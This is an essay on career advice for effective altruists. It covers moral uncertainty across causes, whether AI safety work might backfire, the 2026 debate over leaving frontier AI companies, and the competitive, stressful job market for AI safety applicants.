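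His second argument doesn't require comparing the worldviews. He imagines people with different values who have to agree on how to use resources before they know who will have them. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more than the others will give something to each person's cause. If ten times the money does only twice the good, the rich person loses at most half of what they could have achieved, while the others gain a great deal. An adviser who reaches most of the people looking for an altruistic career is in a similar position to the rich person. But no one made such an agreement, so an adviser who doesn't feel bound by it has broken no promise.

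A moral parliament is a more formal way to share resources. In Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, users give each worldview delegates in proportion to how likely they think it is to be right, and the delegates divide a budget by voting or bargaining. If they split the money in proportion to their numbers, a view with 10 per cent of the delegates controls 10 per cent of the money, whether its stakes are 1,000 or a trillion. This prevents swamping, but it ignores the size of the stakes, which averaging was meant to take into account.

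Rethink Priorities has used a related model to direct donations since it launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026. The organisation is highly sceptical that any one cause deserves all the available resources. The model scores funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks under 14 worldviews. Staff acknowledged that putting any real weight on effects more than 500 years away makes the scores for catastrophic risk very large. To limit this, they assign a combined 30 per cent of the credence to five worldviews that ignore everything beyond 100 years. Some of the more cautious worldviews also favour avoiding funds that might accidentally increase the risk.

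One commenter put the resulting share for animal welfare at 46 per cent. This shows how different the answer can look when several moral views are included, but it still depends on who chooses the views. Another commenter complained that the model gave 60 per cent credence to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and left out the commenter's preferred theory. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* concedes that there is no settled way to combine moral views and that the choice of method affects the result. Its researchers currently take a weighted average of the results from six methods. Because the model has to give every option a single score, it can only roughly represent theories based on duties or rights.

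### A working life is harder to divide

Money suits this approach because it is easy to divide. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund split more than $700,000 between causes in its first round. A community can do something similar with people. If its members have credences of 50, 30 and 20 per cent in three worldviews, it can place people in the corresponding causes in the same proportions.

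One person with the same credences has to choose one cause. If all 100 people choose separately, and each follows the view they find most likely, all of them will enter the first cause. Each decision is defensible, but the other worldviews get nobody, even though the group gives them half of its credence. If each person instead drew lots with odds of 50, 30 and 20, the number entering the first cause would nearly always be between 40 and 60, without anyone having to organise it. However, a lottery takes no account of skill, so it would be better to agree on the numbers and then decide who goes where based on skill.

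A person could also work on the causes in turn, spending 20 years of a 40-year career on the first, 12 on the second and 8 on the third. But if someone's yearly output in a field rises in proportion to the years they have already spent in it, the three shorter careers would together produce only 38 per cent as much as a single long one. Switching works better for people whose skills transfer easily, such as managers and accountants, and for anyone who thinks the most important years for AI will soon be over.

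Donating lets people act on their other moral views without giving up their main job. Someone who earns $100,000 at an AI safety organisation and gives away a tenth of it could pay for about 100 years of healthy life each year, using Karnofsky's cost estimate for malaria charities. The donation doesn't make up for the loss of a talented campaigner, though.

Some careers are themselves a compromise between moral views. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Susan must give a drug to a human, to a chimpanzee, or partly to each, without knowing whether chimpanzees matter morally. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong whichever view is true, but it is the sensible choice because giving it all to either one might be extremely wrong.

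Work on preventing pandemics could be a good compromise for someone torn between AI risk and global health. Suppose that an AI job is worth 100 on a longtermist view and 10 on a near-term one, that a malaria job is worth 10 and 100, and that a pandemic job is worth 70 on both. Someone who gives the two views equal credence would value the AI and malaria jobs at 55 each and the pandemic job at 70. These numbers are invented, but an adviser who looks only for the best job on one view could easily miss an option like this.

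People with different values can also trade. A person who cares most about global health might take an AI job that suits her unusually well if a friend who cares most about AI promises to donate to malaria charities in return. Both could be happier with the result, but the deal would have to survive decades of changing jobs, incomes and opinions, and neither could enforce it.

### Studying the question first

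Another way to deal with moral uncertainty is to reduce it. MacAskill and colleagues work through the case of Sophie, who can become a lawyer and support her relatives or join a charity and save 100 lives abroad. She is 95 per cent confident that benefits to her family matter 100 times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5 per cent confident that they matter equally. On those figures she should become a lawyer. But if she could learn for certain which view was right by studying ethics, she would be justified in spending up to 16 years of a 40-year career on it, because there is a small chance she would find out that the charity job was far better.

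Philosophy doesn't give anyone that kind of certainty. In a similar example, a foundation is choosing between malaria nets and hens, and perfect moral information is worth 27 per cent of its budget. Philosophical argument that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time is worth 18.5 per cent, and at 70 per cent it is worth nothing because it would never change the decision. Long study is also a poor choice for someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years.

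However, if a few people study these questions and publish what they learn, thousands of others can use their findings without delaying their own careers. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2 per cent of the resources effective altruists spent on setting priorities in 2025 went to comparing specific projects across causes. Raising that share would take very few people away from AI.

### What an adviser should aim for

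An adviser can act on moral uncertainty better than a single graduate can, because an adviser influences many careers and can try to spread them across causes. But an adviser's own recommendations don't always have to be balanced. Suppose a community has 1,000 members, with 300 working on AI, 400 on global health and 300 on animal welfare, and that its moral credences point to shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. An adviser could send the next 100 recruits to AI, and AI would still have only 36 per cent of the total. If 600 of the 1,000 members already worked on AI, the same advice would move the community further from those shares.

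Rethink Priorities sketched how people might settle such questions in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources*. One group of delegates wants a small, committed movement devoted mainly to AI safety, while others want a mass movement, a committed one that covers many causes, or one that appeals to mainstream donors. The delegates must divide a budget between projects such as AI videos, AI safety fellowships and university groups. Rethink Priorities had no reliable data on how many people each kind of project attracts or how far the recruits share the movement's values, so it offered the exercise as a template and did not endorse the results.

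## Whether AI risk work might do harm

In the calculations so far, the only loss from a failed career in AI safety is the good the person could have done elsewhere. But some critics fear that the work could make a catastrophe more likely. Not knowing whether an action does good or harm on balance is called sign uncertainty, and it troubles people inside the field too. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, thinks effective altruism has probably reduced the risk from AI overall but is highly uncertain.

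### How a doubtful sign differs from a long shot

A project with a 1 per cent chance of doing 1,000 units of good, and no effect otherwise, is worth 10 units on average. If the true chance is half as large, it is worth 5. An error like this can make the project a poor use of time but not a harmful one, and a larger possible benefit always makes the project more attractive.

Suppose another project has a 55 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 45 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is

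0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1.0

A modest programme with a 95 per cent chance of doing 1.5 units of good and a 5 per cent chance of doing 0.5 units of harm is worth more:

0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.4

The ambitious project's value is also much harder to estimate. If p is the chance that the project helps, its value is 20p − 10, so a range for p of 40 to 60 per cent puts the value anywhere between −2 and +2. For the modest programme, an equally wide range of 80 to 100 per cent puts the value between 1.1 and 1.5.

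Higher stakes don't answer the objection that AI safety work may backfire, because they increase the possible harm as well as the possible good. If both are 100 times larger, a range of outcomes from −2 to +2 becomes −200 to +200. Pointing out how much is at stake is a reasonable reply to a critic who thinks the work will probably fail.

A project's expected value is higher if people can stop when they see it doing harm. Suppose any harm becomes visible after a fifth of the work and the worker then leaves. The possible harm falls from 10 units to 2, and the project's expected value rises from 1.0 to 4.6. If there is only an even chance that the worker notices the harm and leaves, the expected value is 2.8. Much of the argument about AI companies is about how likely workers are to notice harm and leave.

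### Safety research that speeds up AI

Companies struggle to sell a model that ignores instructions or insults customers, so research that makes models behave better also makes them more profitable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano and other researchers concerned about safety helped develop it, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT.

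*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) summarises the argument about "prosaic alignment", which roughly means using current kinds of technique to make current kinds of AI behave. Critics doubt that the techniques will work on superintelligence. They argue that companies need the techniques before they can release a model, so the research may speed up releases without making the most dangerous systems safer. It may also prevent smaller accidents that would have frightened people into pausing AI. Supporters reply that researchers are learning a lot that might carry over. They say that, at the very least, the techniques will let people safely use AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and that this AI could help with alignment research.

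A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose researchers need ten more years to learn how to control superintelligence, and companies need eight to build it. Safety work helps if it shortens the ten years by more than it shortens the eight. If 3,000 people work on safety, one more researcher brings the solution forward by about 29 hours. If 100,000 people work on building AI, one more developer brings superintelligence forward by about 42 minutes. A new safety researcher would therefore have to speed up AI by more than about 40 ordinary developers do before causing net harm.

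These invented numbers are reassuring about ordinary research, but less so about the occasional technique that makes a whole industry more productive. They also depend on the research bringing a solution closer. If the critics are right that today's techniques reveal nothing about controlling superintelligence, the new researcher saves no time on safety, and even a 42-minute speedup of AI is a loss. So whether the research applies to superintelligence matters more than how much it speeds up AI.

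### Lending AI companies a good name

People worried about AI also helped create the companies that are now racing to build it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces Sam Altman's decision to found OpenAI to the same writing about doom that now motivates activists. Douglas (2026) recalls in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that one of Coefficient Giving's largest grants in effect bought a seat on OpenAI's board, and that the grant may have exceeded all spending on technical AI safety at the time. When asked what had been bad about the movement's influence, Bensinger gave Anthropic as one of the main examples.

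In the discussion of the 2025 strategy, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller accused 80,000 Hours of doing "a lot of harm" by encouraging smart young effective altruists to join AI companies and improve them from within. Miller accepted that there might have been some hope of this ten years earlier, but argued that the companies had since hired these people, talked about the risks and kept racing towards AGI. He called this safety-washing, meaning that the new staff made the companies look more responsible than they were.

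Miller also objected to the goal of helping AGI "go well". He had seen no principled argument that people could solve alignment, enforce a global treaty in time and go on to flourish. He thought 80,000 Hours should campaign to shut down AGI development if AGI could not be made safe.

A staff member replied that people at the organisation were much less pessimistic about AGI. The staff member thought a pause would probably be good if everyone observed it, and said that working out how to achieve one would fit the new strategy. But they doubted that the whole world would stop developing such a lucrative technology, and thought that trying to make it stop would be a bad strategy.

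That answers Miller's claim that there is no safe path, but not the objection about AI companies. Even if a safe path exists, an employee can give a company undeserved credibility. 80,000 Hours came closer to accepting this in the announcement itself, where it said that staff at AI companies can accidentally do a lot of harm. It thought they needed to stay firmly focused on having a positive impact.

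The organisation's 2024 article *Should you work at a frontier AI company* had also argued that some of these jobs might be among the best for reducing risk, because a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens inside the companies. That may well be true, but Miller's complaint could still hold, because a good security engineer can protect a dangerous model from thieves while also making the company's promises easier to believe.

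### Campaigns that backfire

Political work avoids some of these problems but has its own. Transformer suggests that a small technical community warned people about AI before building a broad coalition to turn their fear and anger into political action. An attack on a chief executive, which people in AI safety condemned, may have been a foreseeable result.

A campaign can also make AI safety look like one party's cause. Suppose it would raise the chance of an international treaty by ten percentage points if both main parties stayed sympathetic, and lower it by ten if one of them turned against the idea. The campaign would improve the chance on balance only if both parties were more likely than not to stay sympathetic. A successful campaign could also do harm if the resulting law restrained only the most careful companies or countries.

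Staying quiet also carries risks. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the AI companies can see what those companies are doing. He points out that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. If he is right, advisers who steer people away from politics for fear of a backlash may be making a greater mistake than those who risk one.

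### Human control and bad values

Even if AI stays under human control, people could use it to do harm. One commenter on the 2025 announcement feared that people would use it to expand factory farming until hundreds of trillions of animals were suffering, a future the commenter thought would be worse than extinction. The commenter suspected that people might always want meat from animals, even if cultured meat were identical, much as some prefer art made by humans.

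In Thorstad's model, halving this century's risk of extinction is worth half of v, the value of a century of life on Earth. If v is negative, AI safety work that halves the risk does harm. Roughly 30 billion farmed land animals, most of them chickens, are alive at any time, or nearly four for every person. If a year of human life is worth 1, the total value of human and farmed animal life is negative when the average farmed animal's year is worth less than −0.27. Including fish and wild animals could change that threshold a lot.

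Fenwick, replying for 80,000 Hours, sympathised with the worry. He said the organisation talks about making AGI "go well" partly because it is concerned about people locking in very harmful values, as well as about extinction. He had no settled view on how likely such lock-in was or how much anyone could do about it, but thought it worth putting more effort into finding out.

Fenwick's reply shows that the danger is within the organisation's scope, but a technique that makes AI obey people will also make it obey the owner of a chicken farm. Losing control of AI might not help animals, though, because a system that cares nothing for people has no obvious reason to care about hens and could spread something worse than farming. The commenter's fear is therefore more a reason to work on what AI systems and their owners value, as some animal advocates already do, than a reason to abandon human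 control.

### The 2026 argument over leaving AI companies

The dispute Miller raised on the forum became much larger in autumn 2026. Joe Benton had just left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Benton described former colleagues who were terrified of what they were building but felt trapped. They thought they might be taking part in enormous harm, but that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

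On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had influenced. Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside the companies was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes got in the way of shipping the next model. He conceded real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that only insiders have.

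Bengio also admitted that for years he had dismissed warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. If someone of his standing could fail to notice this bias for that long, an employee with a large salary and admired colleagues may do no better. However, Bengio also told his readers that people like them were needed at groups like LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that aims to build AI that is safe by design.

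Three weeks later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued in *Against SURA* against the view that the only ethical course was to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). He agrees that the best outcome would be a global pause, ideally lasting decades, and calls working towards one Plan A. Under Plan C, if the world fails to agree on a pause, the companies most serious about alignment would stop together shortly before AI became superintelligent and use whatever lead they had to make it safe. They would then release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Plan C needs those companies to be well ahead and to have good alignment teams, and Alexander fears that SURA would sacrifice both while making a pause little or no more likely.

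Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly racing for national advantage. In both cases, he argued, people decide that they are the good guys and must therefore build dangerous technology first. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead and speeds up its work by two months. If its rival does the same, the lead is still six months, but dangerous AI arrives two months sooner. The plan works only if the careful company can speed up without making its rivals do the same.

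Alexander replied that he also wanted a bargain. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one.

The choice is less stark than Alexander and Bengio make it look. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and products, and start training again if nobody follows. This would keep the alignment team together, so it avoids much of Alexander's objection. Irving adds that a company can define its own pause more easily than it can negotiate a shared one. However, managers would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had really responded.

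The most useful point for career advice may be Zvi Mowshowitz's distinction between everyone quitting and a few people quitting. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone carried it out fully. But he finds it unclear whether a single step in that direction would help or harm, and he expects reasonable versions to help even Plan C. The first ten researchers to resign may alert the public while leaving the safety team intact, but if resignations continued until the last ten left, there would be no safety team.

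Halberstadt thinks refusing a job achieves even less, because many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and someone just as good who cares less about the danger will take the post. But when a post has a strong runner-up, the person who accepts it contributes mostly what the runner-up would not have, such as a better choice of research topic, a willingness to object, or a resignation that makes headlines.

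Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI, doubts that this difference would last. The title of her *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025) gives her view of what happens to people who join a company hoping to change it. Benton's departure shows that some people do notice and leave. But nobody has counted those who joined with similar intentions and stopped objecting, so neither Elmore nor Halberstadt can say how well good intentions protect people.

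### Are proven causes any safer?

Sceptics of AI work often contrast it with malaria nets or cash transfers, whose benefits researchers have measured. The contrast is fair for direct effects. The charity evaluator GiveWell once found five errors in a published estimate that deworming could buy a year of healthy life for $3.41. The corrected figure was $326.43, nearly 100 times as much, but deworming still appeared to do good. Trials can also show that a programme does harm, as they did with Scared Straight, which took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime but made them more likely to offend. Nobody can run a trial to test whether an AI safety programme prevents extinction.

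The contrast is much weaker for long-run effects. *Cluelessness* (2016), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about them. In simple cluelessness, there is no reason to expect good effects more than bad ones, so Greaves thinks people can treat them as cancelling out. For example, helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which may change whom their grandchildren marry. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Saving children's lives may change population growth, economic development and politics, so a donor can't assume that the effects cancel out.

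The dispute over whether saving lives does harm by increasing meat consumption is a good example. Suppose a bed net saves a child who grows up to eat five chickens a year. A chicken raised for meat lives for about six weeks, so each year of human life comes with roughly seven months of chicken life. The chickens' suffering would cancel the benefit if a year on a chicken farm were 1.7 times as bad as a year of human life is good. If the country grows richer and the person eats 25 chickens a year, a year on a chicken farm would only have to be about 0.35 times as bad.

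People who believe that chickens suffer intensely may find that figure plausible. Others reply that parents have fewer children when they expect more of them to survive, so saving a life adds less than one person to the population. Farmland also replaces wild habitats, and nobody knows whether the insects in those habitats have lives worth living. Each reply is reasonable, and each adds another quantity for a donor to estimate.

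The argument that saving lives does harm because the people saved eat meat is hard to use against global health and in favour of AI safety. Preventing extinction also keeps meat-eaters alive, and on average these people eat far more meat than a poor family in a malarial region. The threshold for the world as a whole was 0.27, so someone who rejects malaria nets on these grounds should be even more suspicious of preventing extinction.

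In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes on the EA Forum, argues that people have never thought of many of the outcomes that matter and can describe others only very vaguely, a problem called unawareness. People can't assign a probability to an outcome they are unaware of, so even careful estimates for the outcomes they list may be a poor guide to the total effect. For example, an early funder of AI safety might never have considered that researchers worried about AI risk would start some of the leading AI companies.

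DiGiovanni doubts that anyone who counts all consequences for everyone can show that one intervention is better than another, and this doubt applies to AI safety as much as to malaria nets. In the earlier example, the modest programme was worth 1.4 units. If it also has long-run effects worth anything from −50 to +50, and there is no sensible way to assign probabilities within that range, its total value lies between −48.6 and +51.4, a range so wide that the direct benefit of 1.4 hardly matters.

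One response is to ignore the effects a person has no clue about and act on the rest. This keeps most of the case for malaria nets. It also keeps the part of the case for AI safety that depends on people alive now, but removes the part that depends on trillions of future people. AI work still has the problems described above, because a research technique can speed up AI within a few years and a campaign can backfire before the next election.

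The commenter who feared the spread of factory farming gave 80,000 Hours staff a different argument for robust causes. The commenter thought the effects of most work on AGI were "basically chaotic", whereas improving the world before AGI arrived would help in many possible futures, for instance because AI might copy human values. Fenwick answered that halving malaria deaths in a year would not make AGI noticeably more likely to be aligned. He thought the case for saving those lives was strong because the people matter. That defends global health better than any claim about its influence on AI, but it supports choosing robust causes only for people willing to judge the work mainly by its direct effects.

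### Which AI jobs are most doubtful

"AI risk work" covers jobs with very different chances of doing harm. The table's ratings are rough judgements based on how many of the routes to harm apply to each kind of work, and how directly.

| Work | How it might do harm | Doubt about the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | Brings dangerous AI closer | Very high |
| Alignment research that companies need for their products | Speeds up releases without helping to control later systems | High |
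| Campaigning for a pause | Divides the public, or stops only the most careful developers | High |
| Protecting AI models from theft | Helps a company stay in the race | Moderate |
| Independent testing and incident reporting | Reassures people when the tests miss something | Fairly low |
| Protective equipment and clean air against engineered pandemics | Few obvious ways | Low |

A low rating doesn't make a job the best choice. In the earlier example, the ambitious project is worth more than the modest one if its chance of helping is above 57 per cent, and some people will have good reasons to think their own project's chance is that high. A researcher who can explain why a result would carry over to superintelligence has more reason for confidence than one who is making a chatbot more polite.

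The employer's name is also a poor guide to whether a job does harm. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. That work could make a commercial product more appealing, but it could also influence what powerful AI systems value, and so affect the risk that bad values get locked in. Rating it the same as a job making the model faster would be a mistake.

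People can reduce the doubt by deciding in advance what would make them leave. Halberstadt recommends that anyone joining an AI company state their red lines publicly and explicitly before they start. This would help with the problem Bengio described, because it is harder to explain away a broken promise if other people know about it. A promise to leave if the company becomes reckless would give little protection, because it is vague and much easier to reinterpret than a promise to resign if the company releases a model that has failed its own safety tests.

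Advisers could also help people make a better-informed decision. Remmelt, who wrote *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, complained that readers of the 80,000 Hours job board could go straight from a listing at an AI company to the application page, and estimated that more than half of them knew little about the possible problems. A short warning beside the link, giving the main reasons that particular job might do harm, would take the organisation very little work, and readers who still applied would know what to watch for.

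## Social pressure and poorly suited recruits

80,000 Hours accepts that AI safety work may be wrong for a particular person even when it does good on balance. Critics argue that readers of the advice choose careers under the influence of friends, employers and funders who admire work on AI. Readers can then come to treat a list of important problems as a guide to which people deserve admiration, and may pursue jobs that would suit them badly or that they have little chance of getting.

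### How advice turns into pressure

Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, described the process in *The career and the community* (2019), before the 2025 shift. The piece was about jobs at effective altruist organisations in general. Ngo pointed out that the people who give out money and advice in the movement mostly do this kind of work themselves. They believe in it and don't want to speak badly of their friends' employers, so they encourage newcomers to apply. The newcomers like these people and want to stay in their circle, so they come to see one path as the obvious choice, whatever the written advice recommends.

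Employers unintentionally strengthen the effect. Each wants the best applicants, so it encourages as many people as it can to apply. Having many applicants makes a job look more desirable to others, and a high rejection rate adds to its prestige. Ngo thought that people in this situation easily forget to ask how much worse the sixth-best applicant would be than the fifth, or what the fifth could do elsewhere.

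Ngo had once believed, mainly because of other students, that getting into AI safety would be easy, but could not remember reading that in any 80,000 Hours article. The movement had also told people that it was "talent-constrained", and some talented graduates became disillusioned when they couldn't find jobs in it. Ngo warned that the essay contained many unsubstantiated claims, so it is best read as testimony from someone who knew the community well.

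A year later, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* collected criticisms of the organisation from people whose work its staff admired. One contributor thought the movement recognised about ten legitimate careers when there were dozens. Another said staff wrote as if everyone would read the whole article and any later correction, when most people would remember only the headline. A third worried about encouraging large numbers of people to seek jobs that did not exist.

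One contributor made some of their worst career decisions after thinking very carefully about them. They had sensed that a big decision would make them unhappy, but couldn't explain why. They thought 80,000 Hours' tools made people more likely to mistakenly ignore such feelings, though they didn't accuse the organization of telling people to do so.

Status still matters to some people at the centre of the movement. In a podcast interview recorded in June 2026, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours said she worked hard mainly to have an impact, but also to be admired for it. Her guest, the psychology researcher Spencer Greenberg, thought people in such communities could end up competing over who pushed themselves hardest. Neither said that status had drawn anybody into the wrong cause, and the evidence that it does remains anecdotal.

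Money is a less straightforward influence. MATS, a fellowship that pairs people with mentors in AI safety research, offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. That is attractive to many students but a pay cut for a senior engineer. AI companies can pay far more, but few newcomers get offers from them. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it found that the companies filled many safety engineering jobs with engineers they already employed.

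A high salary is a respectable reason to take a job if the person gives the money away. Pay distorts career choices when people want the money for themselves but tell others and themselves that they chose the job for its impact.

### A graduate with two options

Social pressure does the most damage when it makes people forget everything except how important a cause is. A simple formula adds two other considerations:

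value of trying = importance of the cause × personal fit × chance of getting a job

Suppose AI has an importance of 5 and biosecurity 2. A graduate with a background in public health would be fully productive in a biosecurity job but only a fifth as productive in an AI job. She has a 40 per cent chance of getting the biosecurity job and a 10 per cent chance of getting the AI job.

AI: 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1

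Biosecurity: 2 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.8

Trying for a career in biosecurity is worth eight times as much as trying for one in AI, although AI is two and a half times as important. The table shows how the value of trying for AI changes with different assumptions.

| What is different | Value of trying for AI |
|---|---|
| She would be fully productive in AI | 0.5 |
| She has a 40% chance of an AI job | 0.4 |
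| Both of these | 2.0 |
| AI has an importance of 40 | 0.8 |

Being better suited to AI work or more likely to be hired for it would not be enough on its own to justify choosing AI here, but the two often occur together because employers try to pick people who will do the job well. A computer science graduate could easily have both advantages, and should then choose AI.

The formula also shows how modest overconfidence can lead to a bad choice. If the public health graduate thinks her fit for AI is 0.6 and her chance of a job is 30 per cent, she will value the attempt at 0.9 and choose AI. Each estimate is three times the true figure, and because the errors multiply, she overestimates the value of the attempt by a factor of nine.

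However, the formula is misleading if she can apply for both kinds of job. Suppose her fit for AI really is 0.6, so an AI job would be worth 3 and a biosecurity job 2. With a 10 per cent chance of getting the AI job, trying for AI alone is worth 0.3. Trying for AI first and falling back on biosecurity if she fails is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.02, which is more than the 0.8 from going straight for biosecurity.

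This plan works only if the attempt leaves her other options intact. If a year of retraining for AI cuts her chance of a biosecurity job from 40 per cent to below about 28 per cent, she would do better to skip AI. Filling in a few forms is unlikely to reduce her chance that much, but leaving her field for a year might.

### Many applicants and few places

The chance of getting into MATS has fallen as more people have applied. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 round and 126 of them, or 5.7 per cent, received offers. A commenter on Hazell's *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026) put the 2024 rate at about 15 per cent.

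Other programmes are similarly selective. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, Pivotal estimates its own acceptance rate at 3.5 per cent and says that many AI safety programmes accept between 1 and 5 per cent of applicants. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob reports more than 700 applications for the first session of a three-day workshop for experienced professionals. The organisers enlarged the workshop but still turned most applicants away. SPAR, a research mentoring programme, was less selective, accepting about 18 per cent of applicants in one recent round, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025).

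Jobs can be harder to get than fellowships. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side.

These rates make the field look somewhat harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. If 2,000 people all apply to the same five fellowships, and each fellowship has 100 places, every fellowship accepts 5 per cent of its applicants, but a quarter of the applicants get a place, provided that nobody takes two.

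The more serious shortage is of jobs after the fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, about twice the number of full-time staff that the 2025 headcount found in the whole field. Some fellows will return to university or take related jobs elsewhere, but there can't be a new AI safety post for each of them.

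The interviews by MATS help explain why employers complain of a shortage while rejecting hundreds of applicants. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors properly, so organisations look for people who need little supervision. An adviser who says that AI safety needs more talent is right about experienced researchers, but may give a student false hope. The phrase "talent-constrained" misled graduates in much the same way before 2019.

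### What happens to the people who don't get in

Very little is known about what unsuccessful applicants do next. Thomas-Walters examined 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a follow-up of the people it rejected, or of any other comparison group. Most already have what they need for such a follow-up, since they score applicants and keep their contact details, and applicants' later jobs and publications are often public.

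MATS could start by comparing the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list with the 126 who received offers. If those on the waiting list are nearly as likely to be working in AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship may mostly be selecting people who would have entered the field anyway, and missing out would do an applicant little harm. A large gap would suggest that the fellowship makes a difference to people's careers and that rejection sets applicants back a lot.

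One commenter wanted MATS to choose at random among its best applicants. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, objected that AGI may be only a few years away and that accepting slightly weaker fellows could do serious damage. His objection to a lottery is reasonable, but MATS could compare its fellows with applicants on its waiting list without changing whom it accepts.

For now, the best information about unsuccessful applicants comes from interviews. Of the 18 professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, seven had come to feel they couldn't keep trying. Most of the 18 had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

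Some of this effort was useful. Five had started their own projects and three more were considering it. Most of the interviewees came forward after an earlier article about problems with recruitment, so people with a grievance may be overrepresented. The interviews show that the downsides can be serious, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

Even successful fellows often remain in temporary work. A commenter on Hazell's post cited a MATS follow-up of 18 people five months after they finished an extension of the fellowship. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Eighteen people are far too few for a reliable unemployment rate. Among 647 former fellows, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 11.1 per cent had gone on to another fellowship.

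MATS also surveyed its former fellows in 2025 and received 123 replies, but it warns that the respondents are heavily skewed towards successful people who have stayed in touch. People who left the field unhappy have little reason to reply.

### The strain on people who get in

People can get the job they wanted and still be poorly suited to it. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a well-connected newcomer who was fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in the field, but who burned out quickly during a summer residency and moved back towards a conventional career. The author, who took part in the same residency, didn't think workload alone was to blame. Colleagues talked about AI over lunch, housemates worked on it, and it came up again at evening events.

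Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, farmed animal welfare and other causes popular with effective altruists, and discussed the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Sixty per cent reported imposter syndrome, a fear that they were secretly not good enough, and 59 per cent reported some burnout. Psychological difficulties had led 45 per cent to consider cutting back or leaving, and 52 per cent said the difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness.

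Those high figures don't show that AI work is worse than other work. The survey mixed several causes, and people who were struggling may have been more willing to answer. A commenter on Hazell's post compared the results with studies of academics, including one of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in which 51 per cent had considered leaving because of their mental health. AI safety may simply have the usual problems of competitive research jobs, such as short contracts and long hours. The survey could also understate the problem, because it missed people who had already left.

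Imposter syndrome doesn't show that someone is in the wrong job either, since many capable people have it. But fit depends partly on temperament. The commenter who stayed out of AI safety to protect their nerves also wondered whether people like them might hold back their colleagues, and asked whether 80,000 Hours could suggest alternatives. Staff had written nothing official on this, but pointed to advice for people who find a cause convincing without feeling motivated to work on it.

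The commenter's choice is easy to defend even if AI matters more than anything else they could work on. By the earlier figures for importance, someone equally productive in both fields would do 5 units of good a year in AI and 2 in biosecurity. Two years in AI before burning out would produce 10 units, while 20 years in biosecurity would produce 40. They would have to last eight years in AI to do as much good. The calculation changes if the next two years matter far more than later ones, as some people at 80,000 Hours might argue, but temperament would still matter a lot.

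### Is applying a cheap way to find out?

Defenders of the advice often say that people should apply and let employers judge their fit. Pivotal argues more carefully that an applicant's own chance may be well above the average, and that a fellowship can be valuable enough to justify applying even when the chance is small. The case is weaker for busy people or those with well-paid alternatives. Pivotal worries most about promising people who see an acceptance rate of 3.5 per cent and give up.

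Some people should ignore their doubts. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by someone who joined a group mentored by OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026, despite having no machine-learning experience on their CV. They advise applying even if you don't feel qualified. But successful applicants are more likely to write such posts than people who followed the same advice without success.

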